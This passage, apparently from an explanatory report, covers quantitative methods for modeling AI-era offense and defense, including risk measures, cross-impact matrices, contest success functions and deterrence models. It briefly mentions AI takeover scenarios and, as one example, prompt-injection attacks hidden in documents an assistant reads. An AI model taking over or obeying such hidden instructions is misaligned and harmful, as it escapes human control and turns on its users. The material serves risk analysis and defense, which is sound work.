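| Largest loss with at least a 1-in-1,000 chance in a year | $5 million | $40 million |

The data center is better on three measures and eight times worse on the last. The right measure to use depends on whether the clinics could survive a $40 million loss.

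Each measure has limitations. The cost ratio leaves out the number of attackers, and it can change as both sides spend more. The chance of at least one success does account for the number of attempts. It equals 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N* for *N* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *s*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the familiar complaint that attackers need only one weakness, and this formula quantifies it. If defenders cut *s* from 1% to 0.2% while cheap AI raises *N* from 100 to 1,000, the chance of at least one success rises from 63% to 86%. But this measure counts a stolen password and a ruined city equally. Expected harm combines size and frequency, so many small losses can produce the same figure as one enormous loss. A worst-case measure needs a cutoff, such as the 1-in-1,000 chance in the table, because almost anything has a catastrophic worst case without one.

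### A catastrophe that can happen only once

If the harm is human extinction or an irreversible collapse, the worst case is the same under every policy, so it can't help anyone choose between them. Calculating expected harm requires assigning a number to how bad that outcome would be, and that number will dominate the result.

The best measure here is the chance that the catastrophe happens at all before a stated date. If *p*₁ is the risk in the first year, *p*₂ the risk in the second year for a world that has survived the first, and so on up to year *T*, then

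chance of catastrophe = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₜ), with *t* = *T*

If the catastrophe would be equally severe under every policy, ranking policies by its probability gives the same order as ranking them by the expected harm from it, so a modeler doesn't have to assign a value to extinction. That value is needed only to decide how much to spend on lowering the probability, or how many smaller harms to accept in exchange.

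Averaging losses over the years is misleading because it treats a terrible year as something that good years can make up for. Suppose country A loses $1 billion to attacks every year. Country B usually loses nothing, but each year it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that destroys everything it has, worth $900 billion. B's average loss in a year when it still exists is lower, at $0.9 billion, but it has a 9.5% chance of being destroyed within a century. B's defenders probably couldn't detect this risk from past data, since a century of records would show no losses about nine times in ten, and they couldn't learn from the attack itself because B would no longer exist.

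Averaging can also make the danger look too large. Suppose a modeler thinks that the annual risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%. Putting the average of 1% into the formula gives a 63% chance of catastrophe within a century. The correct figure is 43%, because the chance over the century is zero in one scenario and 87% in the other. The modeler has to work out the chance over the century in each scenario before averaging.

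Modelers of AI takeover have to rely mostly on scenarios. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* notes that there are no historical examples and no consensus on which threats are most plausible, and it uses two scenarios that differ in the AI's abilities, the timeline and the way it takes over. It makes sense to report the chance of catastrophe for each scenario as well as any combined figure, since a defense that halves the risk in one may do nothing in the other. Expected harm is still the better measure for ordinary cybercrime, where a hospital can lose money one year and keep operating the next.

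## Building a cross-impact matrix

The chance of a catastrophe before a given date usually depends on several developments that affect one another. If attackers get a new capability, a government may fund a defense in response, and the research behind that defense may help other attackers. Asking experts about each development separately leaves out these links. Computer Sciences Corporation's *Study Plan to Identify Long Term National Telecommunications Needs and Priorities* (1974), a handbook for NASA, lists this as a weakness of the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers after each round. It discusses cross-impact analysis as a remedy.

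A *cross-impact matrix* is a table that shows, for each pair of possible events, how the occurrence of one changes the probability of the other. It makes a good first model of co-evolution because it can include the effects of dangerous capabilities and defenses on each other, and because a modeler can build one from expert judgment when there is little data.

### From a card game to a forecast

The method began as a card game called *Future*. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer designed it in the mid-1960s for Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company, which gave away thousands of copies to mark its 100th anniversary. Each card described a possible event and its probability, and players rolled a 20-sided die to find out whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read how it affected other events. The card might raise the probability of event 12 by 10 percent and lower that of event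 53 by 15 percent.

Players could also invest in an event they wanted to bring about. As Gordon recalls in *Cross-Impact Method* (1994), the best strategy might be to invest in a different event that would make the desired one more likely. In 1968 Gordon and his colleague Hayward programmed a computer to play the game many times and count how often each event happened. Those counts gave each event a new probability that took the other events into account.

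### Filling in the table

The modeler first chooses the events, usually between 10 and 40. Anything left off the list can't affect the result, so a list of dangerous capabilities with no defenses produces an argument that treats defenses as fixed.

Each event has to be something that clearly will or won't have happened by a stated date. *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid* (Schindler, 1979), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, adopts three rules for wording events: describe one event at a time, be specific, and leave out the cause. "Hospitals become safer and richer because of AI" breaks all three rules, while "By the end of 2028, half of American hospitals install urgent security updates within a week" follows them.

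Next, experts estimate each event's *initial probability*, the chance that it happens by the stated date. Schindler cites research in favor of having experts estimate alone, discuss their estimates face to face, and then estimate alone again. The experts then fill in the matrix by estimating, for each pair of events, how probable each event would be if the other happened. Both estimates are needed because a new weapon may greatly increase the chance of a defense while the defense has little effect on the chance of the weapon.

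Some answers will be impossible given the initial probabilities. Suppose event A has a 50% chance and event B a 60% chance. In 100 imagined futures, A happens in 50 and B in 60, so both must happen in at least 10. An expert who also thinks that B rules out A has made a mistake somewhere.

To find the limits in general, write P(A | B) for the probability of A if B happens. The futures that contain A divide into those with B and those without it:

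P(A) = P(B) × P(A | B) + [1 − P(B)] × P(A | not B)

Solving for P(A | B) gives

P(A | B) = {P(A) − [1 − P(B)] × P(A | not B)} ÷ P(B)

The remaining unknown, P(A | not B), must lie between 0 and 1. Setting it to 1 gives the lowest possible value of P(A | B), and setting it to 0 gives the highest:

[P(A) + P(B) − 1] ÷ P(B) ≤ P(A | B) ≤ P(A) ÷ P(B)

If the lower limit is below 0, it is set to 0, and if the upper limit is above 1, it is set to 1. In the example, P(A | B) has to be between 17% and 83%. (Gordon's text first has the inequality sign for the lower limit backwards, but the example uses the limit correctly.) When an estimate falls outside the limits, the experts have to decide whether to change the estimate or the initial probabilities.

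### Running the matrix

To let the computer change an event's probability several times in a row, Gordon uses *odds*, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Multiplying the probabilities themselves can give results above 100%. For example, an event that starts at 50% and becomes 2.4 times as likely would end up at 120%.

In his example table of four unnamed events, event 2 raises the probability of event 1 from 25% to 60%. The odds of event 1 rise from 0.33 (0.25 ÷ 0.75) to 1.5 (0.60 ÷ 0.40), an *odds ratio* of 4.5, so the program multiplies the odds of event 1 by 4.5 whenever event 2 happens. If something else had already lowered the probability of event 1 to 15%, its odds would be 0.18, and event 2 would raise them to 0.79, a probability of 44%.

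Gordon and Hayward's first program used a different formula, which could raise a 20% probability to 36% at most. Schindler explains that Selwyn Enzer objected to this limit and switched to ratios. The limit would be a serious flaw in a model of AI risk, where one breakthrough might make an unlikely attack likely.

The program also needs to know what happens to event 1 if event 2 doesn't occur. Event 2 has an initial probability of 40%, so the first equation above gives

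0.25 = 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × P(1 | not 2)

and P(1 | not 2) is only 1.7%. An expert who chose 60% may not have meant that event 1 is almost impossible without event 2, so it is worth showing experts these implied figures.

A run of the matrix then goes as follows:

1. The program picks an undecided event at random.
2. It draws a random number between 0 and 1. The event happens if the number is below its current probability.
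3. It multiplies the odds of the undecided events by the ratios for that event happening or not happening.
4. It repeats these steps until it has decided every event.

After many runs, an event's new probability is the share in which it happened. Schindler reports a finding that average probabilities settled within about 50 runs. Fifty runs is far too few for rare catastrophes, since one with a 4% chance would happen only about twice. Reliably telling a 4% risk from a 3% risk takes several thousand runs. With only a few events, a modeler can calculate the probabilities exactly without simulation.

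### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Let D be the event that attackers get a dangerous capability by 2030, with a probability of 60%. Let F be the event that defenders deploy the matching defense in time to meet it, with a probability of 40%. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if D happens without F, 1% if both happen, and 0.2% if D doesn't happen.

Write *d* for the probability of D, and *f* for the probability of F if D happens. Then

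chance of catastrophe = *d* × [*f* × 1% + (1 − *f*) × 10%] + (1 − *d*) × 0.2%

If the defense is as likely with the danger as without it, *f* is 40%, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.6 × (0.4% + 6%) + 0.4 × 0.2%, or 3.9%. Other assumptions about how D and F are related give very different results:

| Assumption | *d* | *f* | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 60% | 0% | 6.1% |
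| Defense independent of the danger | 60% | 40% | 3.9% |
| Danger spurs the defense | 60% | 60% | 2.8% |
| Defensive research spreads the capability | 90% | 20% | 7.4% |

In the third row, the government is more likely to pay for the defense once it sees the danger coming. The coherence limit caps *f* at 40% ÷ 60%, or 67%, so 60% is possible. But a value of 60% implies that the defense has only a 10% chance of being deployed if the danger never appears. That might be right for a vaccine against one engineered virus, but it is less plausible for clean indoor air, which people may want anyway.

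In the last row, researchers publish work that the defense needs, and attackers use it. The capability becomes more likely and arrives sooner, so the defense is less often ready in time. The overall probability of F must now be at least 0.9 × 20%, or 18%, and it can reach at most 28%, which would require the defense to be certain to be deployed whenever D doesn't happen. A modeler who changed *d* and *f* but left F at 40% would have an impossible matrix.

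The defensive program amplifies the danger in this case, raising the risk from 6.1% with no defense to 7.4%. The deployed defense still helps, since with *d* at 90% the risk would be 9.0% without it. The harm comes from the research that spread the capability. To bring the risk back to 6.1%, the program would have to raise *f* from 20% to about 36%.

None of these defenses would bring the risk down to the 0.2% it would be if attackers never got the capability. Even a defense that always arrived in time would leave it at 0.7%.

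In this example, the two initial probabilities only loosely constrain the risk. If D has a 60% chance and F a 40% chance, *f* could still be anywhere from 0% to 67%, and the risk would fall from 6.1% to 2.5% across that range. The formula uses the probability that the defense exists when the danger does, which forecasts of defensive technologies often omit.

A modeler can also test which guesses matter most. When D and F are independent, halving the 10% figure lowers the overall risk from 3.9% to 2.1%. Halving the 0.2% figure changes it by only 0.04 percentage points, so if the experts have time to discuss only one number, it should be the 10%.

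### Counting the defense twice

The easiest way to get such a model wrong is to add a defense that the experts' estimates already include. Suppose a modeler asks an expert for the chance of catastrophe if attackers get the capability. The expert thinks there is a 40% chance of a defense, and that the risk is 1% with it and 10% without it, so the expert answers 6.4% (0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 10%). The modeler takes this as the risk without the defense. The modeler also believes the defense would cut the risk by 90%, and so calculates 0.4 × 0.64% + 0.6 × 6.4%, which is 4.1%. The overall risk then comes out at 2.5% when it should be 3.9%.

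The opposite mistake is also possible. If the expert gives 10% as the risk without any defense, and the modeler assumes that figure already accounts for one, the calculated overall risk is 6.1%.

Gordon describes two ways to ask experts for initial probabilities. Experts can judge each event as if none of the others had happened, and the matrix then adds the interactions. Or they can estimate each event with all the others in mind, and analysts then use the matrix to check whether the judgments are consistent and to test changes. The coherence limits above apply only to the second kind of estimate. Schindler suspects that in practice experts consider the other events, but incompletely and unsystematically, which would mean their estimates don't quite fit either kind.

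A version of this mistake was built into the first cross-impact computer program. It changed the other probabilities when an event happened but left them alone when it didn't. If an estimate of 6.4% already includes a 40% chance of a defense, the program should lower it to 1% when the defense arrives and raise it to 10% when it doesn't. Without the increase, the average is 4.2% instead of 6.4%.

A large recent survey shows how hard this problem is to avoid. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a Delphi study in which 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts answered once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for a world with "pragmatic mitigations".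 With mitigations, the average estimate fell from 21.5% to about 12% for dangerous AI capabilities, and from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks.

These are useful starting figures, but it is unclear which defenses they include. Business as usual means that governments and organizations continue their existing practices, but one expert may have expected ordinary cybersecurity to improve a lot by 2030 while another expected no improvement. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. A modeler who starts from 12% and then lowers it to account for better screening of DNA orders may be counting that screening twice.

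The dangers also overlap. An AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk, so adding 21.5% and 21% would count some catastrophes twice. Respondents weren't asked how likely the catastrophes were to happen together, so the survey can supply a matrix's initial probabilities but not the links between them.

A modeler can ask experts for four figures to prevent double counting: the risk with the defense, the risk without it, the chance of the defense, and the overall risk. An expert who answers 1%, 10%, 40% and 6.4% is consistent. One who gives the same first three answers but an overall risk of 10% probably left the defense out of the overall figure. A full matrix allows a similar check. If the initial estimates were meant to include everything, running the matrix should roughly reproduce them. If catastrophe becomes much less likely, the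 matrix may be counting a defense twice.

### What the matrix leaves out

A matrix of *n* events needs *n*² − *n* conditional judgments, so ten events require 90 and forty require 1,560. Gordon warns that people are likely to tire before they finish.

The judgments may also be poor. Gordon concedes that nobody has shown people estimate conditional probabilities more accurately than ordinary ones. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods that developers of artificial general intelligence could borrow from other industries, recommends cross-impact analysis before important decisions such as releasing a model. But it found only theoretical arguments for the method's accuracy, and no empirical studies. Consistent estimates are weak evidence of accuracy, because an expert can be consistent and still be wrong about every event.

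A table of pairs also can't properly represent defenses that work only in combination. Suppose an outbreak in a city has a 10% chance of becoming a catastrophe, or 1% if the city has both an early-warning network and a response team. The city has a 50% chance of having each, independently. The chance of catastrophe is then 7.75% overall and 5.5% if the city has the network, with the same figure for the team. A modeler who converts these figures to odds ratios and applies both gets 3.9% for a city with the network and the team, instead of the correct 1%. For a city with only the network, the matrix gives 7.1%, but the actual risk is 10% because nobody can act on the warning.

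Asking about every combination of three events would fix this, but that would take 360 more judgments for ten events and 29,640 for forty. It is more practical to add a single event for a combination, such as "the city has both a warning network and a response team", where there is good reason to expect the combination to matter. The worked example avoided the problem because it included a direct question about D and F together. Defenses that share a weakness need similar care, because they can fail together.

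The order in which the program processes events causes more trouble. In one of Gordon's examples, about the chemical industry, the experts judge that more government intervention would raise the chance of declining returns on research from 20% to 40%. But when he makes the intervention certain and runs the matrix, the chance rises only to 29%. The other effects in that test also shrink by about half. This is probably because the program processes events in random order, so in about half the runs it determines whether returns decline before it processes the intervention. A defense tested this way would seem about half as effective as the experts believed. The modeler can avoid this by having the program process causes before their effects. Gordon and Hayward's first program similarly started with the events that had to come first.

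Even then, the matrix records only whether an event happens by the final date. A defense that arrives a month after the attack counts the same as one that arrives a year before it, unless the modeler includes timing in the event's definition, as was done for F. Splitting the forecast into shorter periods helps, and continuous-time models can track the timing of attacks and defenses more closely.

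Experts may also disagree about what the question means. In Gordon's four-event table, event 2 has a 40% chance of happening, and if it does, event 1 has a 60% chance, so the chance of both is 24%. But the table also gives event 1 a 25% chance, and event 2 a 50% chance if event 1 happens, which makes the chance of both 12.5%. The 60% and 50% estimates are both within the coherence limits, but they contradict each other as ordinary conditional probabilities. They could both be right if "if event 2 happens" means "if event 2 happens *first*". Schindler reports that people often understand the question this way, and that many find it confusing. Under that reading, the coherence limits no longer strictly apply.

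This matters most when someone uses the matrix to test a policy. In the case where danger spurs the defense, D and F happen together 36% of the time and F happens 40% of the time, so if the defense is deployed, there is a 90% chance that attackers have the capability. The defense is only a sign that the danger has appeared, so a modeler who made F certain and raised D from 60% to 90% would wrongly treat the defense as a cause of the danger. For a policy test, the modeler should ask what would happen if someone *made* the event happen.

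### Looking for futures that hold together

Some critics argued that expert judgments are too rough to support complicated probability calculations. *Cross-impact balance analysis*, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed in 2001, uses less precise judgments. Experts list the main factors and a few possible states of each, such as high or low spending. They then score how strongly each state promotes or hinders every state of the other factors, usually from −3 to +3.

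The method identifies *consistent* scenarios. For each factor in a scenario, an analyst adds up the influences of all the other factors on each of its possible states. The scenario is consistent if no factor has another state with a higher total. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) illustrates this with five people who influence one another's opinions. Each can agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent, which makes 243 combinations, but only two are consistent. Two of the people, Tom and Ray, hold the same opinion in both, even though neither influences the other directly.

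A small invented example applies this to AI-assisted hacking. It has three factors: whether attackers have wide or narrow access to hacking AI, whether spending on defense is high or low, and whether defenders publish their flaw-finding tools.

| Influence | Score |
|---|---|
| Wide access promotes high spending | +2 |
| Narrow access promotes low spending | +2 |
| High spending promotes publishing the tools | +2 |
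| Low spending promotes keeping them private | +1 |
| Published tools promote wide access | +3 |
| Private tools promote narrow access | +3 |

The opposite state gets the same score with a minus sign, so wide access counts −2 toward low spending. Two of the eight combinations are consistent. One has wide access, high spending and public tools, and the other has narrow access, low spending and private tools. On these judgments, the future that a fixed-defense argument assumes, with wide access and low spending, is inconsistent and wouldn't last, because wide access pushes spending up.

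But a combination that the method discards as inconsistent could still exist for a while, and a catastrophe could happen during that time. If access spreads in one year and spending takes four years to catch up, the method leaves out the dangerous period in between. The analysis also can't replace a risk calculation, because it gives no probability for either of the two remaining futures and no estimate of the harm. It is useful for finding which combinations deserve a closer look, and for making people state why they think defense will or won't respond.

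*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) addresses some of these limits in a study of Germany's energy system. The study divides 2025 to 2050 into five-year steps, varies each score according to the panel's confidence, and adds random shocks. This version still moves toward stable scenarios, and Ross and Ross acknowledge that it doesn't model sudden breaks with the existing system.

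They also use a language model to play all five experts on the panel, which makes a large matrix much cheaper to fill in. The model generates the experts' debate and scores the influences, leaving a transcript of more than 250,000 words that people can check. Using a model would also help with Gordon's problem of experts falling asleep. However, five experts played by one model may share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent experts.

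### Uses in AI risk

No published cross-impact matrix seems to pair dangerous AI capabilities with the defenses against them and estimate how each changes the other's probability. The closest work is *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022), which breaks the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as the speed of progress, competition between countries and international governance, with 47 possible conditions in total. Five of the dimensions concern control, including technical safety and companies' safety standards, so protective measures can vary within the framework.

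*Risk assessment at AGI companies* presents this line of work as cross-impact analysis, but Kilian and colleagues use a related method, general morphological analysis, which lists the possible combinations of conditions and removes the contradictory ones. They asked experts to rate the likelihood and impact of each condition separately, then averaged the ratings for each pair. An average can't show whether one condition changes the chance of the other. Strong international governance and a sudden leap in AI capability would get the same combined score whether governance made the leap less likely or had no effect on it. To turn the framework into a co-evolution model, someone would have to ask the experts how the conditions in each pair affect each other.

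## Modeling what each side spends

A cross-impact matrix records whether a defense exists, but not how much anyone spent on it. A hospital that spends $10,000 on security and one that spends $1 million may both count as having a defense. To include spending, modelers use a *contest success function*, a formula that calculates an attack's expected success from what the attacker and the defender each invest. Success can be the chance of a break-in, the area of land captured or the number of files stolen, and investment can be money, soldiers or hours of work.

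Bressler, Trager and Dafoe use a common version for wars between two countries:

chance that the attacker wins = *kA* ÷ (*kA* + *D*)

Here *A* is what the attacker spends, *D* is what the defender spends, and *k* is the number of dollars of defense it takes to match one dollar of attack. If *k* is 1/3, the attacker has to outspend the defender three to one for an even chance.

In this function only the ratio of *A* to *D* matters, so if both sides double their spending, the attacker's chance stays the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, point out that some definitions of the offense-defense balance contain the same assumption. If $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defense, calling the balance 3:1 implies that $6 million just overcomes $2 million. This assumption can fail when the defense is a border wall. A wall along half the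 border does little, because the attacker goes around it, while twice the money closes the whole border. France built the Maginot Line along part of its eastern border but didn't extend it along the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap when it invaded in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

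They therefore hold the ratio of spending constant, for example at one to one, and calculate how much the attacker achieves as both sides spend more. In their models of invasion and of hacking, growing investment on both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender, a pattern called *offensive-then-defensive scaling*.

### Armies on a border

Suppose a border has ten places where an invader could cross, and at most 10,000 soldiers can usefully fight at each. Each defending soldier puts two attackers out of action. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly across the crossings, while the attacker concentrates its army at as few crossings as the limit allows. The ten crossings and the two-to-one ratio come from an example by Garfinkel and Dafoe, and the army sizes are invented.

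| Size of each army | Defenders at each crossing | Crossings attacked | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 8,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 12,000 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 12,000 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 8,000 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 0 |

With the smallest armies, the attacker outnumbers the defender ten to one at the crossing it chooses. Larger armies can't maintain that ratio because the crossings are already full. With 50,000 soldiers on each side, the attacker outnumbers the defender only two to one and fails at every crossing.

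The share of attackers who get through falls throughout the table, from 80% to zero. The attacker gains at first only because it sends more soldiers. The choice of measure matters here too, because a modeler who measured success by that share would see no phase that helps offense.

The model assumes that all crossings are alike, that no reinforcements arrive during a battle, and that losses grow in proportion to the size of the opposing force. Garfinkel and Dafoe relax these assumptions and find that the basic mechanism still works. They also cite a far more detailed model, with several dozen parameters, that produces the same rise and fall. The result depends more on surprise, because a defender that knew which crossing to protect could mass its army there and win at any size in the table. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies ran a long deception campaign to keep German forces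 spread along the coast.

### A hundred flaws

In software, the weak points are flaws. A *zero-day* is a flaw that an attacker knows about but the people who could fix it don't. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides find flaws independently, that no new flaws appear, and that each side finds flaws in proportion to its effort until none are left.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side finds any given flaw with probability *p*, and the defender repairs everything it finds. Then

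flaws that only the attacker finds = 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws only the attacker finds, on average | Chance that there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | about 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 9.5% |

As both sides find more of the flaws, the average number that the attacker finds and the defender misses rises to 25 and then falls, as in the invasion model. But an attacker who needs only one such flaw is as likely to have one when both sides find 99% of the flaws as when both find 1%. To bring that chance below 10%, the defender has to miss no more than about one flaw in a thousand.

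The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the flaws. If both sides had such an agent and their finds were independent, about 18 flaws in 100 would be known only to the attacker. That is below the peak of 25, which occurs when each side finds half the flaws, but still about twice as many as when each side finds 10%. Ordinary software may be different, since nobody knows how many flaws it has.

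The result changes if one side searches better. If the defender finds 90% of 100 flaws and the attacker finds 50%, the attacker finds five that the defender missed. If the shares are reversed, that number is 45. If the defender always finds twice as large a share as the attacker, the number peaks at 12.5 as both improve, and falls to zero once the attacker can find half, because the defender then finds them all. If the attacker always finds twice as large a share as the defender, the number rises to 50 before it falls.

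There may also be many attackers. If ten attackers search independently and each is as good as the defender, the number of flaws that at least one attacker has found and the defender has missed peaks at about 72, when each searcher has found about 21% of the flaws. The dangerous phase is therefore worse and comes earlier than in the two-sided model, unless defenders also pool what they find.

The defender benefits when both sides find the same flaws. Suppose 50 of the flaws are easy, so each side finds 90% of them, and 50 are hard, so each side finds 10%. Each side still finds half the flaws overall, but the attacker finds only nine that the defender misses, compared with 25 when all flaws are equally hard. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools may overlap more than people do in the flaws they find, which could offset some of the attacker's early gain.

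New flaws have the opposite effect. If a program gains ten new flaws every year and each side finds 99% of them, the attacker has a 9.5% chance each year of finding at least one that the defender missed. Over ten years the chance is 63%, the same as for 100 flaws at once. The defender has to keep finding and repairing flaws indefinitely, and its backlog grows if it finds them faster than it can repair them.

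Defenders can catch up much faster if one repair removes a whole family of weaknesses. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, consider attacks on AI systems, such as instructions hidden in a document that an AI assistant reads. Suppose there are 100 such attacks and the defender tests one at random in each round. Under their formula, if each repair blocks only one attack, blocking all 100 takes about 519 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten families of ten and each repair blocks a whole family, it takes about 29.

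This calculation holds only if every repair works and survives later updates, and if the number of possible attacks is limited. When developers let an AI system handle longer conversations, they make new attacks possible. A defender may then eventually block each attack and still be vulnerable to some at any given moment.

### Where the defender can't cover everything

Offensive-then-defensive scaling depends on *saturation*, which the defender reaches by fully covering every weak point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship can reach saturation against missiles. Suppose each side fires the same number of missiles, each defensive missile has an 80% chance of stopping its target, and half of the missiles that get through hit the ship. On average, one missile hits if each side fires ten, and ten hit if each side fires 100. In principle, the ship could surround itself with a solid wall of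 missiles, but they would start interfering with one another long before that.

They find saturation more plausible, though far from certain, for swarms of drones, which can hover, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn.

Saturation also fails when the defender can't repair a weak point and has to keep watching it. Suppose a company has 100 weak points, such as employees whom a criminal might trick, but only enough security staff to watch 20. If each side finds half of them, the attacker has about 40 unwatched ones to choose from. If each side finds 99%, the attacker has about 79. Better searching helps only the attacker here, because the defender already knows of more weak points than its staff can watch.

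A contest success function also has to describe the right kind of conflict. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish growth in the quantity of an existing weapon from the arrival of a new one. When Britain and Germany built more and more dreadnoughts, an analyst could have kept the same function and put in larger numbers. The introduction of the dreadnought called for a new function, and both sides had to learn how to fight with the ship partly by trial and error. An analyst can likewise keep the same function for AI that finds more flaws of familiar kinds. If an AI invented a new kind of attack, the analyst would need a new function and could not predict the attack's effect from the table of 100 flaws.

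### Letting the defender respond

So far, the model has assumed that spending grows on both sides without explaining why. In reality, a new threat gives defenders a reason to spend more. Maxwell Tabarrok, a writer on economics and technology, argues that because of this response, most forecasts of damage from new weapons are upper bounds.

He compares them to the "peak oil" predictions of the 2000s that civilization would collapse as oil ran short. The price of oil reached a record in 2008, but civilization did not collapse. The forecasters had projected scarcity and high prices but left out the new sources and substitutes that high prices would encourage. If oil goes from $100 to $200 a barrel, a plastics manufacturer that can replace each barrel with $150 worth of vegetable oil will switch.

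Tabarrok applies the same reasoning to assassination. In the 19th century, guns were so inaccurate at a distance that an assassin had to get close to a president. Later rifles could kill from half a kilometer away. The Secret Service responded by buying an armored car and putting presidents behind bulletproof glass. Similarly, if $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will buy any protection that stops the drones for less than the carriers are worth.

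In general, suppose a threat would cost an unprotected defender *H*, while protection costs *c* and leaves an expected loss of *H′*. The defender buys the protection only if *c* + *H′* is less than *H*, so its total cost can't be more than *H*. Tabarrok also offers historical evidence in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, which finds almost no long-run trend in war deaths per person since 1400.

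The logic is sound for a defender who bears the whole loss and can act in time, but an upper bound may be close to the true value. Critics object that Tabarrok assumes countermeasures will stay cheap. If protecting each carrier costs $6 billion, the navy may lose no carriers to drones and still have to stop building them.

The ratio function from the start of this section shows how little a response can achieve. Suppose both sides have $1 million at stake, and each chooses the spending that is best for itself given what the other spends. Each spends *k* ÷ (1 + *k*)² of that amount.

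| *k* | Each side spends | Chance that the attack succeeds | Defender's spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | $90,000 | 10% | $190,000 |
| 1 | $250,000 | 50% | $750,000 |
| 9 | $90,000 | 90% | $990,000 |

Suppose AI raises *k* from 1/9 to 1. A fixed-defense forecast keeps the defender's spending at $90,000. The attacker then raises its spending to $210,000 and succeeds 70% of the time, so the defender's total cost is $790,000. If the defender adjusts its spending too, its total cost is $750,000. Tabarrok is right that the forecast is an upper bound, but the defender's response removes only $40,000 of the forecast $600,000 increase. If *k* then rises to 9, the defender cuts its spending back to $90,000 because an extra dollar now buys little protection.

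This result depends on the function. If a $100,000 wall could stop every attack, the defender would buy it and the danger would be over. So the modeler needs evidence about how much protection the next dollar of defense would buy, and Tabarrok's examples are cases where it bought a lot.

Organizations may not buy even cheap protection if the loss falls on someone else. Suppose a flaw would cost a software company $1 million and its customers $20 million, and repairing it costs $3 million. The repair would save $18 million overall, but the company would be $2 million worse off for making it. Other organizations have a strong incentive to protect themselves but lack the money or staff.

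Adjustment also takes time. Presidents still rode in open cars in 1963, when a rifleman killed John F. Kennedy. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe give a larger example from the Second World War. Germany's fast armored attacks overwhelmed both France in 1940 and the Soviet Union in 1941. Both countries had strong reason to adapt, but France lost too quickly to learn from its mistakes. The Soviet Union lost four million soldiers in half a year, but it had enough territory to retreat, and by 1943 its army was much better at stopping such attacks. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, the modeler has to ask whether the defense can be ready before the first serious attempt.

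Finally, total harm can exceed the upper bound if what defenders buy also helps attackers or sends them to weaker targets.

### Making an attack not worth trying

In the million-dollar contest, both sides chose their spending at the same time. A defender that commits first may discourage the attacker from trying at all. In what economists call a *Stackelberg game*, one side moves first and the other sees the move before responding. Majumdar and Chavan use one to work out how much a defender has to invest.

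In their model, both sides race to find a weakness in a system. If the defender finds it first, the attacker gets nothing. An attacker that finds it first breaks in and profits until the defender repairs the damage. The defender can pay to find weaknesses faster, which makes a break-in less likely, or to repair faster, which makes a break-in shorter.

Let *f* be the rate at which the defender finds the weakness and *g* the rate at which it ends a break-in, so that a break-in lasts 1 ÷ *g* on average. The attacker chooses an effort *a*, pays *c* for each unit of it, and finds the weakness at rate *ra*. It earns *v* for each unit of time that it stays inside. Its chance of winning the race is *ra* ÷ (*ra* + *f*), which is the ratio function again, and its expected profit is

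(*v* ÷ *g*) × *ra* ÷ (*ra* + *f*) − *ca*

The first small amount of effort earns *vr* ÷ (*fg*) per unit and costs *c*. Further effort earns less and less, so if the first bit isn't worth its cost, none is. The attacker therefore doesn't search at all when

*f* × *g* ≥ *vr* ÷ *c*

In the paper's main numerical example, *v* is 4 and *r* and *c* are both 1, so the threshold is 4. The defender starts with *f* and *g* equal to 1, and the attacker breaks in 50% of the time. If the defender doubles both rates, their product reaches 4 and the attacker gives up. Quadrupling either rate alone would also work.

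The condition gives a quick way to compare how AI helps each side. If AI makes both sides ten times faster at finding weaknesses, *f* and *r* both rise tenfold, and a defender that could deter attacks before still can. If AI also speeds up repair, the defender gains. If it also makes each unit of the attacker's effort cheaper, the attacker gains. A forecast that counts only the attacker's faster searching leaves out the defender's faster searching, the faster repair, and the attacker's lower costs.

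Deterrence may not be worth its price. Suppose each unit of time that the attacker spends inside costs the defender 8. Raising the finding rate by one costs 1.5, and raising the repair rate by one costs 2. From the paper's formulas, the defender's main options come out as follows:

| Defender's choice | Extra spending | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing more | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
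| Minimize the total | 1.40 | 1.63 | 3.03 |
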